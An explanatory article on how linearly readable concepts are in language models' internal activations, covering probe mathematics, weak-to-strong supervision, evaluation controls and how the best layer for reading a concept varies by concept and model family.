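# How easily language models' concepts can be read linearly, by layer and by scale

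## What linear accessibility measures and why it matters for weak supervision

Linear accessibility is how easily a linear classifier can recover a concept from a language model's internal activations. The concept might be the sentiment of a review, the truth of a statement or the correct answer in a classification task. Researchers measure this by training such a classifier, called a linear probe, on the activations while leaving the model unchanged. Linear accessibility matters for weak supervision, in which a capable model learns a task from a less capable model's flawed labels. If the capable model already represents the relevant concept in an easily readable form, those labels may be enough for it to learn the task.

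### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer in turn updates these vectors.

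In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sport, and drop the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts work by addition. Leaving aside some rescaling, the arithmetic for a layer is:

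vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes it as a shared channel that every layer reads from and writes back to. What an early layer writes can therefore persist to the end, even if no later layer uses it.

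A model's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Probes most often read the residual-stream vector of one token after one layer. A 20-token sentence in a 32-layer model yields 640 such vectors, and a concept may be easy to recover from some of them and practically impossible to recover from others.

### The linear probe

To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects statements and labels each one true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). The model processes every statement, and the researcher records h, the vector at a chosen layer and token. The probe then has one weight for each number in h, together with a constant b:

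p(y = 1) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The term w·h is a weighted sum of the activations. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any sum z into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. Fitting the probe changes only w and b. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction each activation vector lies.

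The linear accessibility of a concept is how well a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's internal activations, predicts that concept on examples not used to fit it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares these probes to thermometers because they take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. A probe's score means little without the layer, the token and the number of labels used to fit it.

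### Present, readable, used

People have drawn conclusions of very different strength from a good probe score. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, found earlier studies taking it as a sign of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these words. Some went further and took the score as evidence of how the model does its own task. It helps to keep three claims apart:

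- Information about a concept is *present* if some function of the activations, however complicated, could recover the concept.
- It is *linearly readable* if a weighted sum and a threshold are enough.
- The model *uses* it if the model's output depends on it.

The claim that information is present in a layer is very weak. The text of a statement, together with knowledge of the world, already settles whether the statement is true, so in that sense the information is there before the first layer runs. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information as the photograph, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph. By the data processing inequality, processing an input can lose information about it but never add any. Yet when Alain and Bengio put linear probes on ResNet-50, an image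 classifier, the error on held-out images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they probed, because the network was putting the information into a form that a linear classifier could read.

In a language model, the inequality applies to the vectors of all tokens taken together, but a single token's vector can gain information from layer to layer because attention brings it in from other tokens. A probe's score at the last token may therefore rise because new information has arrived, as well as because existing information has been rearranged.

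A label can be fully present in a layer and still be unreadable to a linear probe. Suppose a layer holds only two numbers for each statement, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is 1 if the core claim is correct, and x₂ is 1 if the sentence contains "not".

| Statement | x₁ | x₂ | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is in Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 0 | 1 | 1 |

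A statement is true when exactly one of the two numbers is 1, a pattern known as exclusive-or. The two numbers together determine the label, but no linear probe can classify all four statements correctly. Getting the two true statements right requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Getting the two false ones right requires b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These two sums contradict each other, so the best possible linear probe classifies three of the four statements correctly. Standard fitting does worse. With equal numbers of each statement, it ends at w = 0 and gives every statement a probability of 0.5.

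Suppose a later layer adds a third number, the product x₁x₂. A linear probe can now classify all four statements correctly, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 is positive for both true statements and negative for both false ones. The product adds no new information, since the first two numbers determine it. A probe with a hidden layer could have computed the product itself and succeeded on the earlier layer too. The main reason to prefer a linear probe here is that it leaves as much of the computation as possible to the model, so the score reflects what the model has done.

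It is an empirical question whether real concepts behave more like the first layer of this example or the second. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which directions are the best description of all concepts, from a weak version that covers only some. They take the wide success of linear probes as support for the weak version and list many counterexamples to the strong one.

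A concept can be linearly readable while making up only a small part of what a model's activations encode. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated inputs that depended on just two hidden variables. A linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with random weights once the network was about 100 units wide, and did no better on a trained network. But in networks 1,024 units wide, the two variables accounted for about 20% of the variation in the random network's features and 99% in those of a network trained with a penalty on large weights. This was a simulation, and their other tests used vision models, but the same logic applies to language models.

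Models do not always use the information that a probe can read from them. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), on trials where the model had answered incorrectly, a probe on the final layer picked out the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Similarly, *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that during training, networks suppress features they do not need for classification, but that many of these features remain partly decodable.

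To test for use, researchers have to intervene. One method removes the probe's direction from the activations and passes the altered vector on:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing a direction changes the model's behaviour, the model probably used that direction, although the removal may also have damaged other concepts. If nothing changes, the model may have the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note. Results so far are mixed. Belinkov describes one study in which using a probe for grammatical number to adjust activations improved a model's performance on sentences that tested number agreement. In another, researchers removed properties that probes could read very well, and the model's ability to predict words did not necessarily drop by much. A high probe score may therefore be a good reason to suspect that a model uses a concept, but it does not prove that the model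 does.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) expected that people might have to supervise future AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check. As a stand-in for this problem, they had a small model supervise a large one. First they trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. Then they trained the large model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with good supervision.

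They summarized the outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor's accuracy is 70%, the student's is 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 50%. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

Because PGR is a ratio, it can fall when accuracy rises. A larger student with the same supervisor might reach 82% and have a ceiling of 95%. It is two points more accurate than the first student, but its PGR is 12/25, or 48%. PGR is also unreliable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the ceiling were 72%, a student at 71% would again have a PGR of 50%, but its one-point gain over the supervisor could easily be noise. Anyone who claims that larger students learn more from weak labels should therefore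 say whether they mean accuracy or PGR.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that two of its researchers spent a week trying the most promising published methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Agents running on its model Claude then reached 0.97 in five more days. So a low PGR under plain training does not show that the student lacks the ability, because a better training method can sometimes draw out nearly all of it.

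It is not obvious why a student should ever outperform its supervisor, since training pushes it to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretraining has already given the student good representations of many tasks, so the weak labels need only elicit what is there. On this view, the student could learn either the true concept, which agrees with most of the labels, or the rule the supervisor actually computes, which agrees with all of them but may be complicated and new to the student. With limited training, the student may learn whichever rule is easier to learn from its existing representations.

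### Salience, and linear accessibility as a measure of it

In this literature, a concept's salience is how readily a model uses it or generalizes along it. Intuitively, the more salient a concept already is to the student model, the easier it should be to draw out with poor labels.

Some support for this predates the weak-to-strong experiments. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) started from a known failure in which a fine-tuned language model would predict that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from the same kind of model with over 90% accuracy. The model relied on word overlap even though information about the better rule was available.

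They argued that the choice depends on how easy the correct feature is to extract compared with the misleading one, and on how much evidence the training data give against the misleading one. In a synthetic task, the misleading feature was the presence of the symbol 2. When the correct feature was equally simple (the presence of the symbol 1), the network learned to rely on it even when only one training example in a thousand counted against the misleading feature. When the correct feature was that the first and last symbols match, the network kept making errors even with a large share of such examples. Pretrained language models showed the same tendency on grammatical tasks.

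This is good evidence that something like salience matters, but it doesn't make the case for linear probes in particular. Lovering and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to transmit a feature's labels using a classifier, and they trained all of the classifier's parameters. A linear probe on frozen activations could rank the same features differently. Their labels were also correct, whereas a weak supervisor's errors may follow a pattern that the student can learn.

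In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved a version of the intuition for a simplified student, a two-layer network. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search to an s-dimensional subspace that contains the right direction, but has not identified the direction. Training on a weak model's outputs then finds it, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as s^(3/2), regardless of the number of input dimensions. With 10,000 input dimensions and a subspace of 100, that is about 1,000 examples, before constants and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes, among other things, that the weak model is already closely aligned with the target and that the training inputs fall almost entirely within the right subspace. It shows that prior structure in the student can reduce the number of weak labels needed, but not how much of that structure a real language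 model has.

Burns and colleagues proposed linear accessibility as "one possible measure" of a concept's salience to a model, and listed a good definition of salience among the problems they left open. A linear probe can measure accessibility before any weak-to-strong training, so researchers can test whether it predicts how well students learn the concept from weak labels. If salience were identified only by how well students learn, it could not explain why they learn well. However, the probe needs some correct labels, which are missing in the situation that motivates the research.

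The proposal also leaves three questions open. The first is which layer to read, since Burns and colleagues read only the final activations and another layer might give a quite different answer. The second is whether and how the reading changes as models grow and as pretraining goes on. The third, and hardest, is whether any such change explains the better results of larger students or only happens alongside them.

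## Choosing the examples, the probe and the score

Before comparing layers or models, a researcher has to decide which examples to use, which token to read, what kind of probe to fit, how many labels to give it, how to score it and what to check the score against. Some of these choices can change a result as much as switching models.

### The examples

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well models represent the harmfulness of a request, and collects harmful requests from one source and ordinary ones from another. Words like "steal" will appear mostly in the harmful set. A probe can then separate the two sets by those words, which even a very small model encodes. Every model scores near the maximum, so the scores hide any real difference in how well the models represent harmfulness.

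This is a common problem. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained classifiers on only the words and word pairs in 14 public safety datasets. Their AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On half of the datasets, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model reached at least 0.90 with only 32 labels, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

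One remedy is to use minimal pairs, or pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In Wu and Wei's truth dataset, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" is false. Each wrong answer is the right answer for someone else, so "Marine Corps" also appears in true statements. A probe that picks up only on the words should do little better than chance.

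Pairing does not remove every cue, because the words that change may follow a pattern across pairs. For another dataset, Wu and Wei had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite harmful requests and write a harmless counterpart for each. Among about 520,000 pairs, 13,896 more had "never" only in the harmful request than had it only in the harmless one. Editing reduced this excess to 7,377. The truth dataset also contained a cue. Someone's given name often resembles their full name, so a classifier could reach an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about given names without using any factual knowledge.

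The split between training and test examples also matters, because a probe can score well by matching test examples to any near-copies in the training set. Wu and Wei kept all truth statements about a given relation, such as place of birth, on the same side of the split. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, similarly trained on seven types of scenario and tested on the eighth. A random split is an easier test, so its scores are not comparable with scores from splits like these.

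### The token

In the language models discussed here, attention lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. So only the last tokens can carry information about the whole statement, and most truth probes read one of them.

The full stop is sometimes a better place to read activations than the last word. Marks and Tegmark (2023) read the full stop in *The Geometry of Truth*. When they read the last word instead, the main differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. They also found that copying activations from the end of a true statement into a false one made the model more likely to call the false one true, which suggests that the model uses the activations there.

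The final token can become a confound when prompts end differently. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared plain statements ending in a full stop with prompts ending in a colon. They repeated the comparison with a full stop in both and got consistent results in the layers where truth was readable.

A probe can also combine many tokens, but whether this helps depends on the number of labels. Wu and Wei compared a probe on the last token with one that learned how much weight to give each of the last 64 positions. With 100 labels, the last-token probe had the higher AUROC, by 0.028 to 0.065 on three models. With 10,000 labels, the probe with learned weights was ahead by 0.025 to 0.046.

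### Logistic and mass-mean probes

The usual linear probe, p = sigmoid(w·h + b), is a logistic regression. Fitting it means choosing the w and b that minimize

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the training examples and penalizes confident mistakes most. The last term keeps the weights small, and λ controls how strongly it does so. Researchers usually try several values of λ and keep the one that works best on examples set aside for this choice.

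Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler alternative, the mass-mean probe. Its direction is the difference between the average activation of the true statements, μ₁, and that of the false ones, μ₀:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

After subtracting the overall mean from the activations, the probe predicts p = sigmoid(θ·h). For test data from the same distribution as the training data, they add a correction:

p = sigmoid(θ·Σ⁻¹h)

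Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class means. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions where activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. The corrected probe is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s.

Logistic regression and the plain mass-mean probe can settle on different directions, even with unlimited data. Suppose a model represents truth along (1, 0) and some unrelated feature, perhaps formality, along (0.6, 0.8). The two directions overlap, since they are not at right angles. Each activation is

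h = t(1, 0) + f(0.6, 0.8)

where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is 2 for formal statements and −2 for informal ones.

| Statement | h | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, formal | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 4 |
| True, informal | (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.2 | 4 |
| False, formal | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.2 | −4 |
| False, informal | (−2.2, −1.6) | −2.2 | −4 |

A probe along truth's direction, (1, 0), gets two of the four wrong, because formality pushes the score up or down. Along (4, −3), formality doesn't affect the score and the classes separate cleanly. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to this direction, about 37 degrees from truth's, because it leaves the widest gap between the classes. The difference between the class means is (2, 0), which lies exactly along truth's direction. The covariance correction would tilt the mass-mean probe towards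 (4, −3) as well, once a little noise in the activations makes Σ invertible.

The tilt is useful for measuring linear accessibility, which is how well any weighted sum can recover the label, but it is a problem for finding the direction along which the model represents truth, because it depends on what else varied in the training data. Marks and Tegmark therefore dropped the correction when they tested a probe on a different dataset. They found the two kinds of probe about equally accurate on the larger models, although the mass-mean directions usually had more effect on the model's output.

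Wu and Wei found no sign that linear probes for truth miss much of what a more flexible probe could find. With a million labels, adding a hidden layer of 256 units to the probe lowered its AUROC by an average of 0.001 across 13 models.

### The number of labels and the width of the model

A probe's accuracy on its own training data gives almost no information about the model. Poulis and colleagues trained some of their probes on 1,116 statements about cities, using a model whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries. A probe fits these statements perfectly if w·h + b equals 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. This gives 1,116 equations in 4,097 unknowns, so a solution exists for every possible labelling, even one decided by coin flips, unless the activation vectors depend on one another in an unusual way. So Poulis and colleagues scored these probes on 478 other statements.

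The problem gets worse when models differ in width, the number of entries in each activation vector. In the Qwen2.5 family, width grows from 896 in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest. If 5,000 statements were labelled by coin flip, a linear probe could generally fit all the labels in the largest model but would almost certainly fail to in the smallest. For random labels, a perfect fit becomes unlikely once the examples outnumber the probe's parameters by more than about two to one, which is around 1,800 statements for the smallest model. Training accuracy would therefore make the larger model seem to represent the coin flips better.

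Held-out examples solve this problem, but a probe trained on a wide model with few labels can still overfit. A penalty on the weights helps. Another approach is to reduce the activations to a few dimensions first. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) did this in its probes for 784 items, using the 16 main directions of variation out of 2,048. Using the same number of dimensions for every model also gives each probe the same number of parameters. However, this step discards directions that account for little of the variation, and a concept may be easy to read along one of them.

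Held-out scores also depend on the number of training labels. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe that chose between ten emotions was right 58.7% of the time with 80 training examples per emotion and 63.6% with 320. More labels can also change which probe scores best. On the largest Qwen2.5 model, Wu and Wei compared a last-token probe with one that reads every layer at every token. With 32 labels, the last-token probe was ahead by 0.28 in AUROC, but from 10,000 labels onwards the every-layer probe was slightly ahead. It is therefore better to compare models at several label counts, as Wu and Wei did with ten counts from 32 to a million.

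### Accuracy, AUROC and probe error

Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe classifies correctly. It is easy to understand, but it depends on the mix of classes. If 90% of the statements are false, a probe that labels every statement false is 90% accurate. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

Accuracy also depends on the threshold for calling a statement true, whereas AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the statements. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies four of the six correctly, or 67%. It ranks the true statement higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one true and one false statement, so its AUROC is 0.89. On a new dataset, the same probe might rank every true statement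 above every false one but give them all scores above 0.5. Its AUROC would then be 1, but its accuracy would be 50% if the classes were balanced. AUROC is therefore the better measure of whether the information is readable, although anyone who wants to use the probe as a detector still has to find a threshold that works.

Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, gains look smaller as a probe improves. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 seems trivial, but it cuts the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 2% to 1%. Going from 0.60 to 0.61 is the same gain in AUROC and removes only one in forty of the errors. Wu and Wei therefore report probe error:

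probe error = 1 − AUROC

Suppose four models of increasing size have AUROCs of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.975. Their probe errors are 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025, so each model has half the error of the one before, even though progress appears to level off on a plot of AUROC. Wu and Wei's measurements for truth show a milder version of this, with probe error falling from 0.18 to 0.056 between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

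Measuring small probe errors requires clean labels and a large test set. If 1% of the test labels in each class are wrong, even a perfect probe has an AUROC of only 0.99. With 478 test statements, half of them true, an AUROC of 0.98 has a standard error of roughly 0.006, so a difference between 0.98 and 0.99 could easily be noise. Wu and Wei used 36,000 test examples per dataset.

### Controls and baselines

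The simplest control is to shuffle the training labels and fit the probe again. The new probe should do no better than chance on held-out examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports this control for 13 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. On a task with three possible answers, accuracy with shuffled labels averaged 33% and did not tend to rise with model size. With the real labels, accuracy was between 69% and 91%.

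Shuffling the labels can also show how picking the best layer inflates a probe's score. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 across all layers, but the best layer in one setting reached 0.622. With enough layers to choose from, one will score well by chance. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting the score on another.

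Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also training a probe on a control task, whose labels are arbitrary but, unlike shuffled labels, can be learned. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control, its selectivity is only 7 points, and memorization might account for much of the 97%.

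Control tasks have drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, which makes the task unnaturally simple. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when an untrained model replaced the trained one. So accuracy on the control task depends on the model's representations as well as the probe's ability to memorize, and one model could have lower selectivity than another just because it encodes the identity of words more clearly.

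An untrained-model baseline uses the same architecture with random weights. It matters most when models differ in width, because width alone can make a concept more readable, even on held-out examples. This happened in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues. A comparison across sizes therefore needs an untrained baseline at each width. Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, so their claim that these concepts are more readable in larger models depends heavily on minimal pairs and held-out tests.

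A word-only baseline shows how much of the score can be achieved from the words alone. It can be a classifier trained on word counts, or a probe on the model's input embeddings, the vectors for each token before the first layer. Texts also contain other cues, so *Represented but misread* (2026) adds a baseline that uses features such as text length and punctuation.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used several of these checks together. They had a language model write thousands of short texts in pairs, one expressing a concept such as ambition and the other not, and trained probes on seven models. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to around 50% at every layer. When they reduced Llama-3-8B's activations to 40 dimensions, a probe for ambition still reached 78% accuracy at a middle layer, compared with 91% on the full activations. They concluded that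 the probes were not learning the concepts on their own.

A probe on the average of the input embeddings was 87% accurate for ambition, close to the 92% that a last-token probe reached at the final layer. Most of what the probe needed was therefore in the choice of words, even though the examples came in pairs. The shuffled-label control could not have revealed this, because shuffling also breaks the link between words and labels. In longer stories, the last-token probe still tracked where the concept appeared but averaging over tokens did not, so the model's own processing mattered there.

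The same comparison is possible for the ten emotions in *From Encoding to Generation* and the six question levels in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), where probes sorted questions by the kind of thinking they require.

| Concept | Chance | Words only | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 50% | 87% | 92% |
| Ten emotions | 10% | 55% | 64% |
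| Six levels of question | 17% | 73% | 90% |

The emotion probe scores 54 points above chance and 9 points above the word-only baseline. The margin over the baseline is a better guide to what the model's layers contribute.

### What to report

For a reader to compare one accessibility figure with another, each should state:

- the model, its size and width, and whether it is a base or a further-trained version
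- the layer, as a relative depth, and how the researchers chose it
- the token and the exact prompt
- the source of the examples, and what they kept apart between training and test sets
- the type of probe, any penalty or reduction in dimensions, and the number of training labels
- the score, the level of chance, the size of the test set and the variation between repeated runs
- the scores of the shuffled-label, untrained-model and word-only baselines on the same test set

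## Finding the layer where a concept is easiest to read

A concept can be hard to read in one layer of a model and easy to read a few layers later. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell whether a coin was still heads up after a described series of flips. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the probes' AUROC was 0.61 a quarter of the way through the layers, 0.98 halfway through and 0.90 at the end. Someone who probed only the first of these layers would conclude that the model barely tracks the coin.

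### Running a layer sweep

A layer sweep looks for the best layer by training a separate probe at each one:

1. Split the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets.
2. Run each example through the model once and save the chosen token's vector after every layer.
3. Train one probe per layer on the training set, with the same settings throughout.
4. Score every probe on the validation set, plot the scores against relative depth and choose the layer with the highest score.
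5. Score the chosen layer's probe on the test set and report that figure.

One pass through the model produces the vectors for all the layers, so a full sweep usually costs little more than a single probe.

Relative depth is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers, so layer 16 of 32 is at 50%. Some researchers number the layers from zero, and others count the input embeddings as layer 0. In a 32-layer model, a difference of one layer changes the relative depth by about 3 percentage points, so small differences between papers may come from the numbering alone.

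Steps 4 and 5 use different examples because picking the best layer inflates its score. Suppose all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would be about 0.84 on average. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Comparing probes across layers shows only where the label is easiest to read. Even at the best layer, the probe may be detecting something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself. Transfer and causal tests are needed to rule this out.

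### Middle layers against the last layer

The last layer is rarely the best one to read, although people often use it by default. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks from a benchmark for text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts). In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

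The size of the improvement is better evidence than the number of tasks. If all 32 layers of a model were equally good, noise alone would put some other layer ahead of the last in about 31 sweeps out of 32. Noise could explain part of a 2% gain, but could hardly explain a 16% gain. The tasks included clustering and reranking as well as classification, so the result shows how useful the layers are in general, and only partly how easily concepts can be read from them linearly.

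In a later study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) used only linear probes. They ran 24 classification tasks in 31 languages on nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, averaging the vectors of all the tokens in each text. The probes worked best at around 70% depth in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

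They also varied the point inside the layer at which the probe reads. With the rescaling step included, a layer in these models works roughly like this:

u = h + attention output

n = normalize(u)

h′ = u + feed-forward output computed from n

Here h and h′ are the residual stream before and after the layer. The layer's first normalization comes before attention. The second rescales its input, u, to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which gives n. Most probes read h′, but Odonnat and colleagues got their best results from n. They propose always reading n 60% of the way through the model, which avoids a sweep over layers.

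| Model | h′ at last layer | h′ at 60% | n at 60% | Best layer and point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | 55.5% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 64.3% |
| Average of all nine | 58.5% | 59.0% | 60.9% | 61.4% |

When the probe read the residual stream (h′), moving from the last layer to 60% depth raised average accuracy by only half a point, and it lowered accuracy in the smallest Llama model. Switching from h′ to n at 60% depth added almost two more points. The evidence for the 60% rule in the residual stream is therefore weak, and the rule is better used with n.

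It is unclear why n works better. A few tokens may have much longer vectors than the rest and dominate the average over tokens, which normalizing first would prevent. If so, n's advantage should shrink for probes that read a single token.

The 60% rule also needs a test on new models. Odonnat and colleagues chose the depth and reading point that gave the best test accuracy on these nine models and 24 tasks, so their estimate that the rule recovers 86% of the possible gain is probably a little optimistic. Even on these models, the rule failed to beat the last layer in 22% of model-task pairs.

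The final layer is rarely the one where a concept is easiest to read, so Burns and colleagues' final-layer readings may understate how accessible some concepts were to the student models.

### How the peak moves with the concept

Jin and colleagues compared nine datasets on nine models. In Llama 2 they read the same point as Odonnat and colleagues, the normalized vector between attention and the feed-forward network. These are the AUROCs for eight of the datasets in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers:

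| What the probe predicts | First layer | 25% | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a city is in the stated country | 0.472 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.799 | 0.972 | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Sentiment of single sentences from reviews | 0.744 | 0.913 | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.967 | 0.984 |
| Hate speech | 0.814 | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.914 |
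| Sarcasm in headlines | 0.773 | 0.961 | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.966 | 0.955 |
| Truth of harder factual statements | 0.491 | 0.754 | 0.894 | 0.872 | 0.832 | 0.818 |
| Answers to multi-step yes/no questions | 0.608 | 0.712 | 0.827 | 0.805 | 0.774 | 0.744 |
| Whether a coin is still heads up | 0.525 | 0.612 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.961 | 0.900 |

Sentiment is readable from the early layers onward. For whole reviews, the score is within 0.02 of its maximum a quarter of the way through the layers. For single sentences, the score rarely keeps rising to the last layer. In the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, it was 0.979 halfway through, 0.981 at 67% and 0.975 at the end.

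Scores on the multi-step questions and the coin flips instead peak halfway through the model and then clearly decline. The decline is 0.083 for the multi-step questions. With about 460 test questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so this decline is unlikely to be noise.

Jin and colleagues concluded that models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers, and called this "concept depth". The table partly supports this, because scores rise later for harder concepts. At 25% depth, the three hardest rows are between 0.61 and 0.75, while the others are all above 0.88. But the harder concepts peak halfway through this model, while sentiment, an easier concept, peaks at the end. Their argument is also partly circular, because they classed a dataset as easy if probes did well on it in early or middle layers.

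Some of their conclusions would have been different if they had relied on AUROC instead of accuracy. On a dataset of common-knowledge claims, accuracy in Llama 2 was 74% at the first layer and 75% halfway through, and they took such flat curves to mean that the models had already understood the task in the early layers. But the first-layer probe was putting almost every claim in the larger class. Its AUROC was only 0.62, rising to 0.74 by the middle layer. On the single-sentence sentiment data, accuracy at 25% depth was 51% even though AUROC was 0.91, so a plot of accuracy would show a dip caused entirely by a badly placed threshold.

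The best layer for detecting hallucination seems to depend more on the model family than on the dataset. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested linear probes across the layers of three models, using question-and-answer pairs and factual claims. The benchmarks supplied the false answers, so the probes detected falsehoods in supplied text rather than the models' own mistakes. The table gives the best layer for a linear probe, its relative depth and its AUROC.

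| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Mistral 7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 13, 41%, 0.914 | 16, 50%, 0.904 | 19, 68%, 0.915 |
| HaluEval (answers with a source text) | 15, 47%, 0.998 | 18, 56%, 0.998 | 19, 68%, 0.997 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 17, 53%, 0.955 | 14, 44%, 0.960 | 20, 71%, 0.921 |

The Qwen model peaks near 70% of its depth on all three datasets, and the other two models peak around 50%. Odonnat and colleagues found the same difference between Qwen and Llama with newer models, other tasks and a different way of combining tokens, which strengthens the evidence for it. The best layer for one family can therefore be a poor choice for another.

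The layer where a concept can be read can also depend on how different the two classes are. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) used human concreteness ratings to compare words from different parts of the scale in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. Probes separated the most abstract words from the most concrete ones with high accuracy even in shallow layers, but finer distinctions were harder, especially among abstract words. Across models, accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined.

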